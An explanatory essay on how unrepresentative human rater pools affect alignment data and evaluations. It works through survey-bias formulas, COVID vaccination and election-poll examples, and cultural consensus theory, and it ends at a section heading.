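# Which alignment measurements survive unrepresentative human samples

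## Who supplies the human judgements in alignment research

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people want. They usually learn what people want, and how people react to a model's behaviour, by asking them. Participants label texts as harmful or harmless, choose the better of two chatbot replies, answer surveys about AI, and take the same tests as models. They are seldom representative of the people the finished system will affect. Most work through online platforms or for data-labelling firms, and others are students or website visitors who chose to vote.

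How much it matters who the raters are (the people who label, score or compare texts, images or model outputs) depends on what they are asked. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and it answers, "No, and you would know that if you had paid attention at school." A researcher shows a rater the exchange and asks three questions. Is the reply factually correct? Would most people here call it rude? Does it offend you? A retired engineer and a nineteen-year-old shop assistant in the same town will probably agree on the first question, and quite likely on the second. They may disagree on the third, because someone who left school at fifteen to earn a living might take the remark badly while a graduate might find it funny, and neither would be wrong.

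### Where human judgements enter

The simplest human judgement is a label. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes the long-standing practice in which several people label each example and researchers merge their answers into a single "ground truth", usually by majority vote or averaging. Developers use such labels to train models, including safety filters, which are classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. If a majority of labellers vote that a remark is harmless, the filter learns to let it through, and the merged label doesn't record that anyone objected.

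Chatbots also learn from comparisons, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how annotators rank alternative outputs from a language model against some criterion, and how the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. The developer then typically trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people will favour, and adjusts the chatbot to score well with it. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, so they depend just as much on who made them.

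Researchers also use human ratings as the standard for evaluating finished models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares models' choices with about 23,000 human judgements, collected by asking ten annotators per scenario to pick the preferable action. Other researchers randomly assign users to different versions of a system and compare what they then do or believe. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) is a large example, with 4,927 American participants.

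Developers also compare a model's test score with the scores people get on the same test, known as human baselines. The choice of people can raise or lower the baseline. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which older adults from an online work platform did better at analogical reasoning and verbal fluency than older adults from a traditional long-running study. A model that matched the first group would have scored higher than one that matched the second, though both could be called "human-level".

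### The pools

A study's target population is the people its conclusion is about, such as all adults in the United States or everyone who uses a certain chatbot. To get a convenience sample, researchers recruit people who are easy to reach instead of selecting people at random from the target population. Nearly all the human data in alignment research comes from convenience samples, which differ a good deal from one another.

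For years the standard source of human judgements was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Kauffman (2026), who worked there full-time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it launched in late 2005 and at one time had more than 500,000 workers signed up; they answered surveys, moderated content and produced training data for AI. Amazon shut it permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its website notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026). The labels its workers produced and the findings based on them are still in use.

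Much of the academic work has moved to Prolific, where participants choose paid studies from a list. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prolific's active pool in 2026 held 101,954 people in the United States (fewer than one adult in two thousand), 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. So far, these workers mostly answer without ChatGPT, though about 63% of the 2,500 surveyed use it at least weekly. Sehgal and colleagues matched the donated chat histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific records and found that they had used ChatGPT in 1% of 712,930 submissions.

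In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) gave the same survey to American participants from five sources, so differences between the sources are easy to see. The sources included CloudResearch, which, as used in this study, is a recruitment service that began as a layer on top of Mechanical Turk; Qualtrics, which buys respondents from commercial panels; and undergraduates who took part for course credit.

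| Source | Mean age | Women | Bachelor's degree or higher | Chose Republican Party | Chose Democratic Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 39 | 36% | 82% | 29% | 68% |
| CloudResearch | 42 | 51% | 65% | 33% | 56% |
| Prolific | 37 | 68% | 51% | 19% | 63% |
| Qualtrics | 64 | 67% | 42% | 46% | 48% |
| Students | 19 | 62% | 3% | 23% | 55% |

Researchers cause some of this skew themselves. On the first three platforms, Douglas and colleagues admitted only people with at least 100 completed surveys and an approval rating of 95% or more, a common precaution that favours habitual survey-takers. The pools also change over time. Cohen and colleagues mention a blogger who recommended Prolific as a way to earn money in July 2021, and whose readers, mostly young women, visibly distorted its membership. Few of the students had degrees because they had not finished studying yet. Family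 income is a better indicator of their background, and 36% reported more than $150,000 a year.

Many studies rely on Prolific's "representative sample" option. In late 2024, the team behind the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey tested it by giving one questionnaire to 1,510 Americans through that option and to 1,099 through the polling company Ipsos, whose sample closely matched the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. They report in *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* that 51% of the Prolific sample had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39% of the Ipsos sample. Douglas and colleagues had found the same 51% in an ordinary Prolific sample, so the quotas seem not to have changed the education mix. People who had not finished high school made up 0.7% of the Prolific sample and 10.4% of the Ipsos sample. This gap is a problem for the remark about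 paying attention at school, because the people with most reason to mind it are almost absent from Prolific's sample. The Prolific participants also leaned more liberal, and 64% of them had had a conversation with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample.

Prolific's documentation explains that its representative sample option matches the country on age, sex, and either ethnicity or political affiliation, but that everyone in the sample is still a Prolific user. *Human Trust in AI Search* used this kind of sample and still had too few people over 65, because the platform could not find enough of them. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, which covered 13,053 respondents, found that samples with demographic quotas were more representative on several measures but often produced less valid responses, judged by things such as attention,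 effort and honesty.

Much less is known about the contracted raters who shape commercial models. The first preference-trained language models learned from small teams of contractors, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgements still come from a very small pool, sometimes from inside the developer's own organisation. Developers publish little about how they hire raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found a general remark in Google's Gemini reports about considering diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" data work, with no indication of whether it applied to preference data. Few safety datasets report raters' backgrounds. The Community Alignment dataset is a well-documented exception. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes its 3,603 annotators in the United States, France,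 Italy, Brazil and India, hired through a labelling vendor at $28 to $90 an hour. The organisers told them to follow their own opinion. Preference projects often give raters an external rubric instead, in which case their choices measure how well they applied the rubric rather than what they prefer.

Public leaderboards collect votes from any visitor who chooses to compare two models' replies. *Online volunteer laboratories for human subjects research* describes a general worry about volunteers, that people with the time and inclination to take part may be "acutely unrepresentative".

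All these pools differ from a probability sample, in which everyone in the target population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Survey firms approximate one by drawing addresses or telephone numbers at random and inviting the people they reach to join a panel. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared answers from 29,937 American adults, surveyed in the summer of 2021 through three probability-based panels and three opt-in sources, with 28 benchmarks from high-quality government data. The probability-based panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. At a conference, the pollster Langer (2026) repeated the American Association for Public Opinion Research's advice that, for volunteer panels, "claims of 'representativeness' should be avoided".

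### What it means for a measurement to survive

A measurement survives if a narrow sample supports the same conclusion that the target population would. An error of 5.8 points from a convenience sample can therefore invalidate one conclusion without affecting another.

In the late-2024 comparison, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample. These figures are levels, meaning averages or percentages in a population, and they differ by nine points. A researcher could have correctly reported from either sample that most Americans support a ban, but would have needed the Ipsos sample to report that about two-thirds do. If the true figure had been 54%, an error of the same size and direction would have produced an estimate of 45%, and the researcher would have wrongly reported that only a minority support a ban.

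Eckman, Ma and colleagues, in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, show something similar happening inside a trained model. They simulated a population split evenly between people who are readier to call a tweet offensive and people who are less ready, then trained classifiers on labels from pools in which the less ready outnumbered the others by two or three to one. The classifiers' average predicted probability of offence moved away from the population's rate, and moved further as the two types of people grew further apart. Yet the F1 score, which grades the yes-or-no verdicts, hardly changed. A developer who only needs tweets sorted into two piles could live with the skewed pool. A developer who reads the model's output as "the share of people who would be offended" could not. (With hate speech, a rarer label, the pattern was much less stable.)

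A convenience sample can also mislead when its overall result matches the country's. Suppose 30% of both groups take offence at the school remark. If the sample has too few people over 65 and too few people who left school early, the two errors may have cancelled out, and a conclusion about how older users react would still be wrong.

### The hypothesis

The three questions about the remark differ in what determines the right answer. The Moon's distance and the Wall's width determine the answer to the first, whoever the rater is. A norm of the place where the rater lives determines the answer to the second. Such facts and norms belong to a population's shared environment, meaning the language, facts, institutions and norms that its members have in common and can report on. The answer to the third is an attitude, meaning a person's own evaluation, which can differ between people who know the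 same facts and norms.

This suggests the hypothesis that people in a narrow sample can report what is shared in their environment but can't represent other people's attitudes. If so, a few dozen graduates on Prolific could establish for a whole country that the reply is correct and that most people there would call it rude, because they all draw on the same shared knowledge and their individual errors tend to cancel out. They could not establish how many people the reply offends, and hiring more of them would only give a more precise estimate of how graduates on Prolific feel.

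The hypothesis has weaknesses on both sides. Even for shared judgements, the rater has to live in the environment in question, because "most people here" means something different to a Brazilian and to an American. People who speak the same language can also disagree on tasks that look purely factual. Fleisig and colleagues cite image labellers who use different regional names for the same object, or who differ over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". They also describe an experiment that bears on the distinction between the first two questions. Annotators looked at outfits and judged either whether certain features were present or whether the outfit broke a dress code that banned those features. They were less likely to report a violation than to report the features that made it one. If people are more lenient when a judgement could get someone into trouble, then their answers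 to a question about a norm partly reflect their own feelings about enforcing it.

An answer to "does it offend you" may not express an attitude at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often make up an answer on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A representative sample would not fix this, since randomly chosen people can make up answers too.

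Attitudes do not always differ between demographic groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, annotators in every recorded group chose actions that displayed a given trait at similar rates. When groups agree like this, a measurement of attitudes can survive a sample with the wrong mix of groups. But the comparison covers only nationality, age and gender, and everyone in it had signed up to annotate, so it cannot show whether people who would never sign up have similar attitudes.

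## How a missing group changes an estimate

When a sample has the wrong mix of groups, the error in an estimated level depends on how wrong the mix is and how differently the groups answer. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 45 and half are older, and the developer wants to know how many would call a certain reply unsafe. If 30% of the younger half and 50% of the older half would, the true figure is 40%. But if 90% of the developer's raters are under 45, the estimate from all the raters is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 50, or 32%.

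With two groups, the error is always:

error = (a group's share of the sample − its share of the population) × (that group's average − the other group's average)

Older people make up 10% of the raters instead of 50%, and their average is 20 points higher than younger people's, so the error is −0.4 × 20, or −8 points. This assumes that older and younger raters answer as older and younger users in general would. The formula doesn't include the number of raters, so recruiting ten times as many from the same source would leave the expected error at −8 points.

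The majority label is still correct because 32% and 40% are both less than half. If the true figure were just over half, the same error would reverse the label. Similarly, a nine-point error could make majority support for a ban on sentient AI look like minority support.

In the extreme case, a group is missing altogether, like the people who never answer surveys. The error is then the missing group's share of the population times the gap between the average for those who answer and the average for those who don't. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, give an example about spending on clothes. If 60% of people respond and spend $201 a quarter on average, while the other 40% spend $501, the survey's average is $120 too low. If the others spend $228, it is only $10.80 too low at the same response rate. A poor response rate is therefore weak evidence of a large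 error, because the error depends just as much on the gap, which the survey doesn't measure.

### Comparing two models

A developer often needs to know only which of two models does better. Suppose the figures so far describe model A, and the same raters also judge model B's reply to the same prompt.

| Share calling the reply unsafe | Under 45 | 45 and over | All users | Raters (90% under 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
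| Model A | 30% | 50% | 40% | 32% |
| Model B, if 40% of older users object | 20% | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Model B, if 60% of older users object | 20% | 60% | 40% | 24% |

If 40% of older users object to B's reply, B beats A by 10 points among both all users and the raters. The objection rates measured among the raters are 8 points too low for both models, so the errors cancel when the developer subtracts one rate from the other. If 60% of older users object, the models tie among all users, but B leads by 8 points among the raters. This happens because younger people find B safer by 10 points, older people find A safer by 10 points, and few of the raters are older.

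The difference between the models varies between the two groups, which is called an interaction. The error in a comparison is the error in a group's share of the sample times the size of the interaction, here 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. If there is no interaction, the error is zero, however lopsided the sample.

A mild interaction distorts the measured lead without reversing it. If 45% of older users object to B's reply, B's true lead is 7.5 points, but the raters' sample gives 9.5. Both age groups prefer B, so no mixture of them could put A ahead. A skewed sample can produce the wrong winner only if the groups disagree about which model is better.

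The errors also cancel only if the same mix of people judges both models. Suppose the mostly young raters judge A, but a balanced sample judges B. If 40% of older users object to B, the scores are 32% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 2 points instead of the true 10. A developer runs this risk when it compares new ratings with last year's ratings from another platform. Groves and Couper point out that analysts tend to hope such errors cancel, and that unequal response rates are enough to prevent this. Experimenters avoid the problem by assigning people to conditions at random, and many treatment effects are similar across groups.

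### When nobody knows which group is missing

The two-group formula is useful only to someone who knows which groups matter. People who rate chatbot replies for money may differ from everyone else in patience, politics or a dozen other ways that nobody recorded. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that needs no list of groups:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

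Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population, which measures how much people's answers differ. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. It is zero if taking part is unrelated to the answer, and negative if people who would say "unsafe" are less likely to take part.

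To prove the identity, let each person's mark be 1 if they are in the sample and 0 if they are not. The sample average is the population average of mark times answer, divided by f. Subtracting the population average answer leaves the covariance between marks and answers, divided by f. This covariance is the correlation between marks and answers times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the marks is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the middle factor. The proof uses only algebra, so the identity holds for any sample, random or not.

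The three-factor formula gives the same answer as the two-group formula. Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 users and 1,000 of them are raters, 900 young and 100 older. Then f is 0.1, the middle factor is 3, σ is 0.49 and ρ is −0.054. The product of the last three is −0.08, or 8 points.

If the number of raters doubles and the mix stays the same, the middle factor falls from 3 to 2. But ρ moves from −0.054 to −0.082, because twice as many people have been selected with the same skew, so the product is still −0.08. More raters reduce the error only if they change the mix. The mix must eventually change, because the developer will run out of young users, but by then the sample will include most of the population.

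If everyone would give the same answer, σ and the error are both zero, and Meng remarks that a single respondent is then enough. Near-agreement also reduces the error. σ is 0.5 when a population splits evenly on a yes-or-no question and 0.14 when it splits 98 to 2, so with the other two factors unchanged, the error is less than a third as large. This is the mathematical basis for the idea that a narrow sample can show what a whole population shares. But σ describes the whole target population, so unanimous answers from fifty graduates show agreement only among graduates.

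Random selection keeps the correlation ρ down to roughly one divided by the square root of the population size, which is less than 0.0001 for the 137 million Americans who voted in 2016. A sample of volunteers is very unlikely to have a correlation that small. A study's budget largely determines f and the population determines σ, so *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes ρ, the measure of data quality, as the only factor an analyst controls.

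Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample took part. The calculation also requires the true average, which has to come from another source. Elections and vaccination campaigns provide one, so the best-documented cases come from politics and public health, but there is no official count of the people who would find a chatbot's reply unsafe.

### What a large sample is worth

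Meng converts the error into an effective sample size, meaning the number of randomly chosen people whose average would typically be as far off. A random sample of m people has an expected squared error of about σ²/m, provided it is a small part of the population. The squared error of the sample in hand is ρ² × ((1 − f)/f) × σ². Setting the two equal, σ cancels:

m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

The 1,000 raters in the example are worth about 37 random users. So are the 2,000.

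For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng guessed very roughly that all the late polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. To estimate ρ, he compared the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people, with the votes cast. The ρ for voting for Donald Trump was about −0.005. The formula then gives 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.005²), or roughly 400, so on these assumptions the 2.3 million answers gave an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would.

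Meng admits that people find this hard to believe, but the error behind it is ordinary. In an evenly divided race, polls with this flaw would put Trump on 47.5%, a miss of 2.5 points, which is also the typical miss of a random sample of 400. A random sample of 2.3 million would be off by a few hundredths of a point, so almost any error makes 2.3 million look absurd as a measure of the polls' accuracy. The correlation is also not as small as it seems, because when 1% of an evenly divided population responds, ρ can't go beyond about 0.1 in either direction, even if everyone who responds is on the same side.

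*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the exercise for 2024 with the same survey series, by then called the Cooperative Election Study. The survey's organisers had matched 60,000 respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. The correlation for Trump voters was −0.0030, smaller than in 2016 but still present. Before weighting, the state samples ranged from 85 people to 4,222, and each was as informative as a random sample of 12 to 22 people. Vermont's 85 respondents were equivalent to 12 and Texas's 4,222 to 19. The matching had missed a difference the organisers didn't know about, which did about as much harm in large states as in small ones.

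Chooi also used the correlation from 2016 to correct the 2024 estimates in advance. This reduced the typical error in Trump's estimated share of a state's vote from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because Trump's supporters avoided the survey to a similar degree in both years. It required data from a past election.

### Three surveys of vaccination

In the spring of 2021, three online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the surveys' estimates with the CDC's count in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021).

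| Survey | How it reached people | Answers | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations to a random selection of Facebook users | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to randomly selected households | About 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | A panel that Ipsos recruits by post from random addresses | About 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

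By the end of May, the Facebook survey's estimate was 70% and the official figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’*. Bradley and colleagues calculate that a week of the survey's answers in April was less informative than 10 random ones. The official count may have been wrong too, but if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey was still 14 to 20 points too high. The small Axios-Ipsos survey did much better. Its 95% confidence intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

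Both large surveys invited people at random, but they lost the benefit of random selection when most people ignored the invitation. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) put the usual response rate for surveys on Facebook at about 2%. They had helped to run the Facebook survey and were replying to a draft of the study by Bradley and colleagues.

The shortage of people without a college degree can explain only part of the Facebook survey's error. After weighting, their share was still nearly 20 points too low, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But under the two-group formula, a 20-point shortfall produces an error of 17 points only if the two groups' vaccination rates differ by 85 points. Even a large gap of 25 points would produce an error of only 5. The Household Pulse survey corrected for education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points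 too high in late May. Most of the missing people must have differed from the respondents in some other way, and Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics was part of it.

Some of the error may have nothing to do with who answered. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the replies. Reinhart and Tibshirani speculate that unvaccinated people found this version easier to answer honestly because they could say yes on behalf of a relative, but nobody had tested both wordings on the same population. The idea exposes a limit of Meng's identity, which assumes, as Meng acknowledges, that people's recorded answers are true. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a perfect random sample in which only half the people are vaccinated, but an intimidating interviewer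 leads everyone to say they are. Someone who applied the identity to that 50-point error would wrongly conclude that the sample was badly selected. Raters who make up their opinions on the spot could lead to the same mistake.

Large errors were also common outside the United States. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with vaccination benchmarks for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points. Most of the errors were overestimates of the share vaccinated.

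### Whether bias grows with the sample

Increasing the sample size does not change the bias. The estimate from the mostly young raters is 8 points too low on average whether there are a hundred of them or a million, and the Facebook survey would have been just as biased with a tenth of the respondents. Taken literally, then, Bradley and colleagues are wrong to write that small biases "are compounded as sample size increases", as is Kuriwaki's statement to the Harvard Gazette that biases "get worse with bigger sample size".

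As a biased sample grows, the reported margin of error shrinks but the error from the missing group remains, which Meng summarizes as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". With 100 raters, the usual calculation gives 32% plus or minus 9 points. That range includes the true 40%, and it is wide enough to show that the estimate may be wrong. With 1,000 raters the estimate is still 32%, but the margin falls to 3 points, and with 10,000 it falls below 1, so both ranges exclude the true value.

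### Levels and changes in the same survey

Reinhart and Tibshirani's main complaint was that Bradley and colleagues had judged the survey on a task it wasn't built for. Reinhart and Tibshirani wanted to use it to detect changes and compare places, and they thought a steady bias would do little harm to either. On 27 March 2021, one of the survey's worst days for comparing states, a researcher would have needed a random sample of nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did, and a sample of 10 people could not have ranked all 50.

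Bradley and colleagues objected that the bias was not steady, since the error had grown from a few points in January to 17 in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani answered with a model in which half the population is keen on vaccination and half is reluctant. The reluctant are half as likely to be vaccinated at any time and a quarter as likely to answer the survey, so the keen make up 80% of respondents. When 20% of the keen have been vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey's estimate is 18%. When 80% of the keen have been vaccinated, the true rate is 60% and the estimate is 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12 because the gap in vaccination rates between the two groups grows from 10 points to 40, even though the mix of respondents stays the same.

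In this model the survey always exaggerates change by a fifth, and the real survey did almost exactly that. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* that official vaccination rates rose 46 points, from about 16% in early February to 62% in mid-May. The survey's estimates rose 56 points over the same period, from about 21% to 77%.

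The exaggeration is small in estimates of change from one week to the next. Yang and colleagues found a median error of 0.7 points in the weekly change, compared with 12.8 points in the level. The median effective sample size was 15 for the level and 10,113 for the change. In India, where the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 points, it was 2 for the level and 1,922 for the change.

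An effective sample of 10,113 makes the survey seem more accurate than it was. The true rate was rising by only about 3.5 points a week, so an error of 0.7 points is a fifth of the change being measured. Random samples also measure small changes poorly, so the survey looks good by comparison. Someone could have relied on it to tell whether vaccination was speeding up, with more caution about exactly how fast.

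Yang and colleagues also compared women with men. Official records showed women ahead by a median of 7 points, and the survey showed them ahead by 5. The bias differed somewhat between the sexes, so it only partly cancelled in the comparison. The survey showed the correct group ahead but understated its lead by more than a quarter.

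## Questions about facts, language and norms that a population shares

If everyone in a population would give the same answer to a question, a researcher can ask anyone. But people who share a language and a way of life still misread questions, forget things and guess. An anthropologist who asks villagers to name a plant usually doesn't know the right name either, and so can't tell which villagers to believe. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to work out both the answers and each villager's reliability using only the pattern of agreement among them. This method, cultural consensus theory, often needs fewer than a dozen people, and its formulas don't require a random sample. It is the strongest case that some measurements survive a narrow sample.

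Someone who often agrees with other people's answers about a subject probably knows the subject. Tennis players, for example, will mostly agree on questions about the rules because they know the same rules, while people who have never played will guess, and their answers will vary. Romney and colleagues found support for this link between agreement and knowledge in the work of the anthropologist Boster, who led Aguaruna villagers through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. The people who agreed most with everyone else were also the most likely to repeat their own answers when he asked again.

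### From agreement to answers

The method rests on three assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone in the sample. "Correct" means correct within the culture.
- People answer independently, so two of them match only if they know the same thing or happen to guess alike.
- All the questions are equally difficult, so each person has a single level of competence that applies to every question.

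A person's competence, D, is the probability that they know the answer to a question. If they don't know it, they pick one of the L options at random. Someone with a competence of 0.7 on a five-option test knows 70% of the answers and guesses a fifth of the rest correctly, for a score of 76%.

Two people, i and j, can match because both know the answer, which has probability DiDj. They can match because one knows it and the other guesses it, with probability Di(1 − Dj)/L + Dj(1 − Di)/L. Or neither knows it and they make the same guess, with probability (1 − Di)(1 − Dj)/L. Most of the terms cancel in the sum:

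chance of a match = DiDj + (1 − DiDj)/L

A researcher can observe how often two people match without knowing any of the answers. Rearranging the formula then gives the product of their competences:

DiDj = (L × match rate − 1) / (L − 1)

One pair of people gives only the product of their competences, but three people form three pairs, enough to find each person's competence. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla take a true-or-false test. Ann matches Ben on 77% of the questions and Carla on 72.5%, and Ben matches Carla on 65%. The products are 0.54, 0.45 and 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of Ann's competence, 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Ben's is then 0.6 and Carla's is 0.5. Larger groups have many more pairs than people, and Romney and colleagues use factor analysis to find the competences that best fit all the pairs.

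The next step is to infer the answers. Suppose two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.2 both say that a statement is true. Including lucky guesses, they are right with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. If the statement is true, the chance that both say "true" is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If it is false, the chance is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Starting from even odds, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.931 that the statement is true. If the less competent person says "false" instead, the probability is still 0.857. In larger groups, each vote has a weight of ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)), where D is the voter's competence, so the more competent person's vote has more than five times the weight of the other's.

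These formulas don't include the size of the population or the demographic mix of the sample. Since everyone has the same answer key, a researcher only needs people who know it reasonably well.

### Tests on students

Romney and colleagues first tried the method on questions whose answers they already knew. In the student union at the University of California, Irvine, 41 students answered 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge, such as whether Budapest is the capital of Hungary. The competences inferred from matches between the students' answers had a correlation of 0.93 with those calculated from their real scores. The weighted votes gave the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. In two university exams, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89.

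Romney and colleagues picked only four of the 41 students, two strong and two weak, and the method still classified 37 of the 40 questions correctly. For 28 questions it gave one answer a probability of at least 0.99, and all 28 of those answers were right. The three mistakes were on questions where the students had split two against two.

Nine people with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to classify 95% of true-or-false questions with at least 99% confidence. If average competence is only 0.5, 23 people are needed. These samples are smaller than the 300 to 1,000 people test designers often recommend because the consensus method only has to choose between two answers, not place people or questions on a fine scale.

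The students' average competence is a level, and a narrow sample can distort it. They knew about half the answers, and a group of pensioners might have known more or fewer. The correct answers would have been the same for both groups, such as Budapest for the capital of Hungary.

### Contagion and remedies in Guatemala

Weller had asked people in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 to classify 27 diseases as contagious or not, and as needing hot or cold medicines, a distinction from Latin American folk medicine. Romney and colleagues analysed both sets of answers.

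| | Contagious or not | Hot or cold remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Informants | 24 | 23 |
| Average correlation between two informants | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Variation explained by the first factor | 69% | 23% |
| Variation explained by the second factor | 8% | 20% |
| Diseases that everyone classified alike | 9 | 0 |

The factors can be used to check the assumptions. If everyone's answers reflect one answer key, a single factor (competence) should explain most of the pattern of matches, and nobody should have a negative score on it. The answers about contagion passed easily. The informants' average competence was 0.82, and the method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. The answers about remedies failed because there were two factors of similar size and 11 people had negative scores on the first. To see whether the town had two rival systems of belief, Romney and colleagues analysed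 the other 12 people separately, but these people had no common key either.

The people and the format were almost the same in both tasks, so the subject must explain why informants agreed more about contagion than about remedies. Ten people from this town could have told a visitor which diseases the town considered contagious. On remedies, the visitor could only have reported how opinion split. For example, 12 of the 23 informants thought that cancer did not need a cold medicine. That split is a level, and another ten or twenty people might have divided differently.

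A researcher can't tell from a question's wording whether a population shares the answer, but a couple of dozen interviews may be enough to find out. For example, "Does this illness need a cold medicine?" sounds as if it has a local right answer, and many writers had assumed that Latin Americans shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies just as they shared beliefs about contagion.

### Why the method excludes preferences

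Romney and colleagues restrict their method to shared beliefs and write that "preference" data need a different kind of model. Preferences have no correct answers, so a person who disagrees with the majority doesn't necessarily know less.

Suppose nine graduates and one person who left school at fifteen read remarks like the one about paying attention at school and say which offend them. The graduates mostly agree with one another, so the method gives them high competence scores. The tenth person is offended by remarks that the graduates find funny, so their answers get a low competence score and hardly any weight. An honest report of that person's feelings is therefore treated as ignorance. A low score would have been fairer if all ten had said whether most people in town would call the remarks rude, because someone can be wrong about that.

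The mathematics also doesn't handle such people well. Someone who reliably "knows" the wrong answer would have a competence below zero, which isn't possible. Romney and colleagues think a coherent culture in which each person has an idiosyncratic view makes no sense, because its members could not agree on what words mean.

### When most people are wrong

The question that most of the 41 students got wrong was whether an actor named Burton had played Spartacus. They said yes, but Kirk Douglas played him. In Guatemala, 17 of the 24 informants said that polio was not contagious, although it is. Their answers are good evidence of what the town believed about polio, but not of how the disease spreads.

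*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) explains how a majority can be wrong. Superficial information often reaches nearly everyone, while specialised information that contradicts it reaches only a few. For example, when people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many know that it is a large, famous city, but fewer know that the capital is Harrisburg.

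They also give a numerical example, in which a clue that a statement is true reaches 80% of people if the statement is true and 70% if it is false. Starting from even odds, someone who gets the clue should be only 53% sure that the statement is true. But if the statement is false, 70% of people get the clue and vote "true", and a consensus method would count this large majority as strong evidence that the statement is true. McCoy and Prelec's solution is to ask people to predict one another's answers as well.

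A representative sample would not correct errors like these, because most people in it would make the same mistake. The measurement would therefore be wrong whether the sample was narrow or representative. People from Harrisburg would be a better source on the capital of Pennsylvania than a cross-section of Americans, just as doctors would be a better source on polio. This problem mostly doesn't arise with questions about language and norms, because a remark that nearly everyone in a town considers rude is rude there.

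Shared errors can also break the assumption of independence, because people who picked up a mistake from the same source did not reach their answers independently. Language models are an extreme case, since they learn from overlapping collections of text. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) took questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and prompted ten models to answer as people in each of ten countries would. (The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are far behind the best current ones.) The models' consensus answers matched the human ones on at least 80% of questions about perceptions of corruption, but on fewer than half of those about perceptions of science and technology. On both subjects, the models agreed with one another more than people did. A researcher who used the models as informants would therefore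 have seen strong agreement on both, and could not have told from it that most of the answers about science and technology differed from people's. Human raters who looked up their answers in the same chatbot would create the same problem, though Prolific's workers rarely seem to use one.

### More than one answer key

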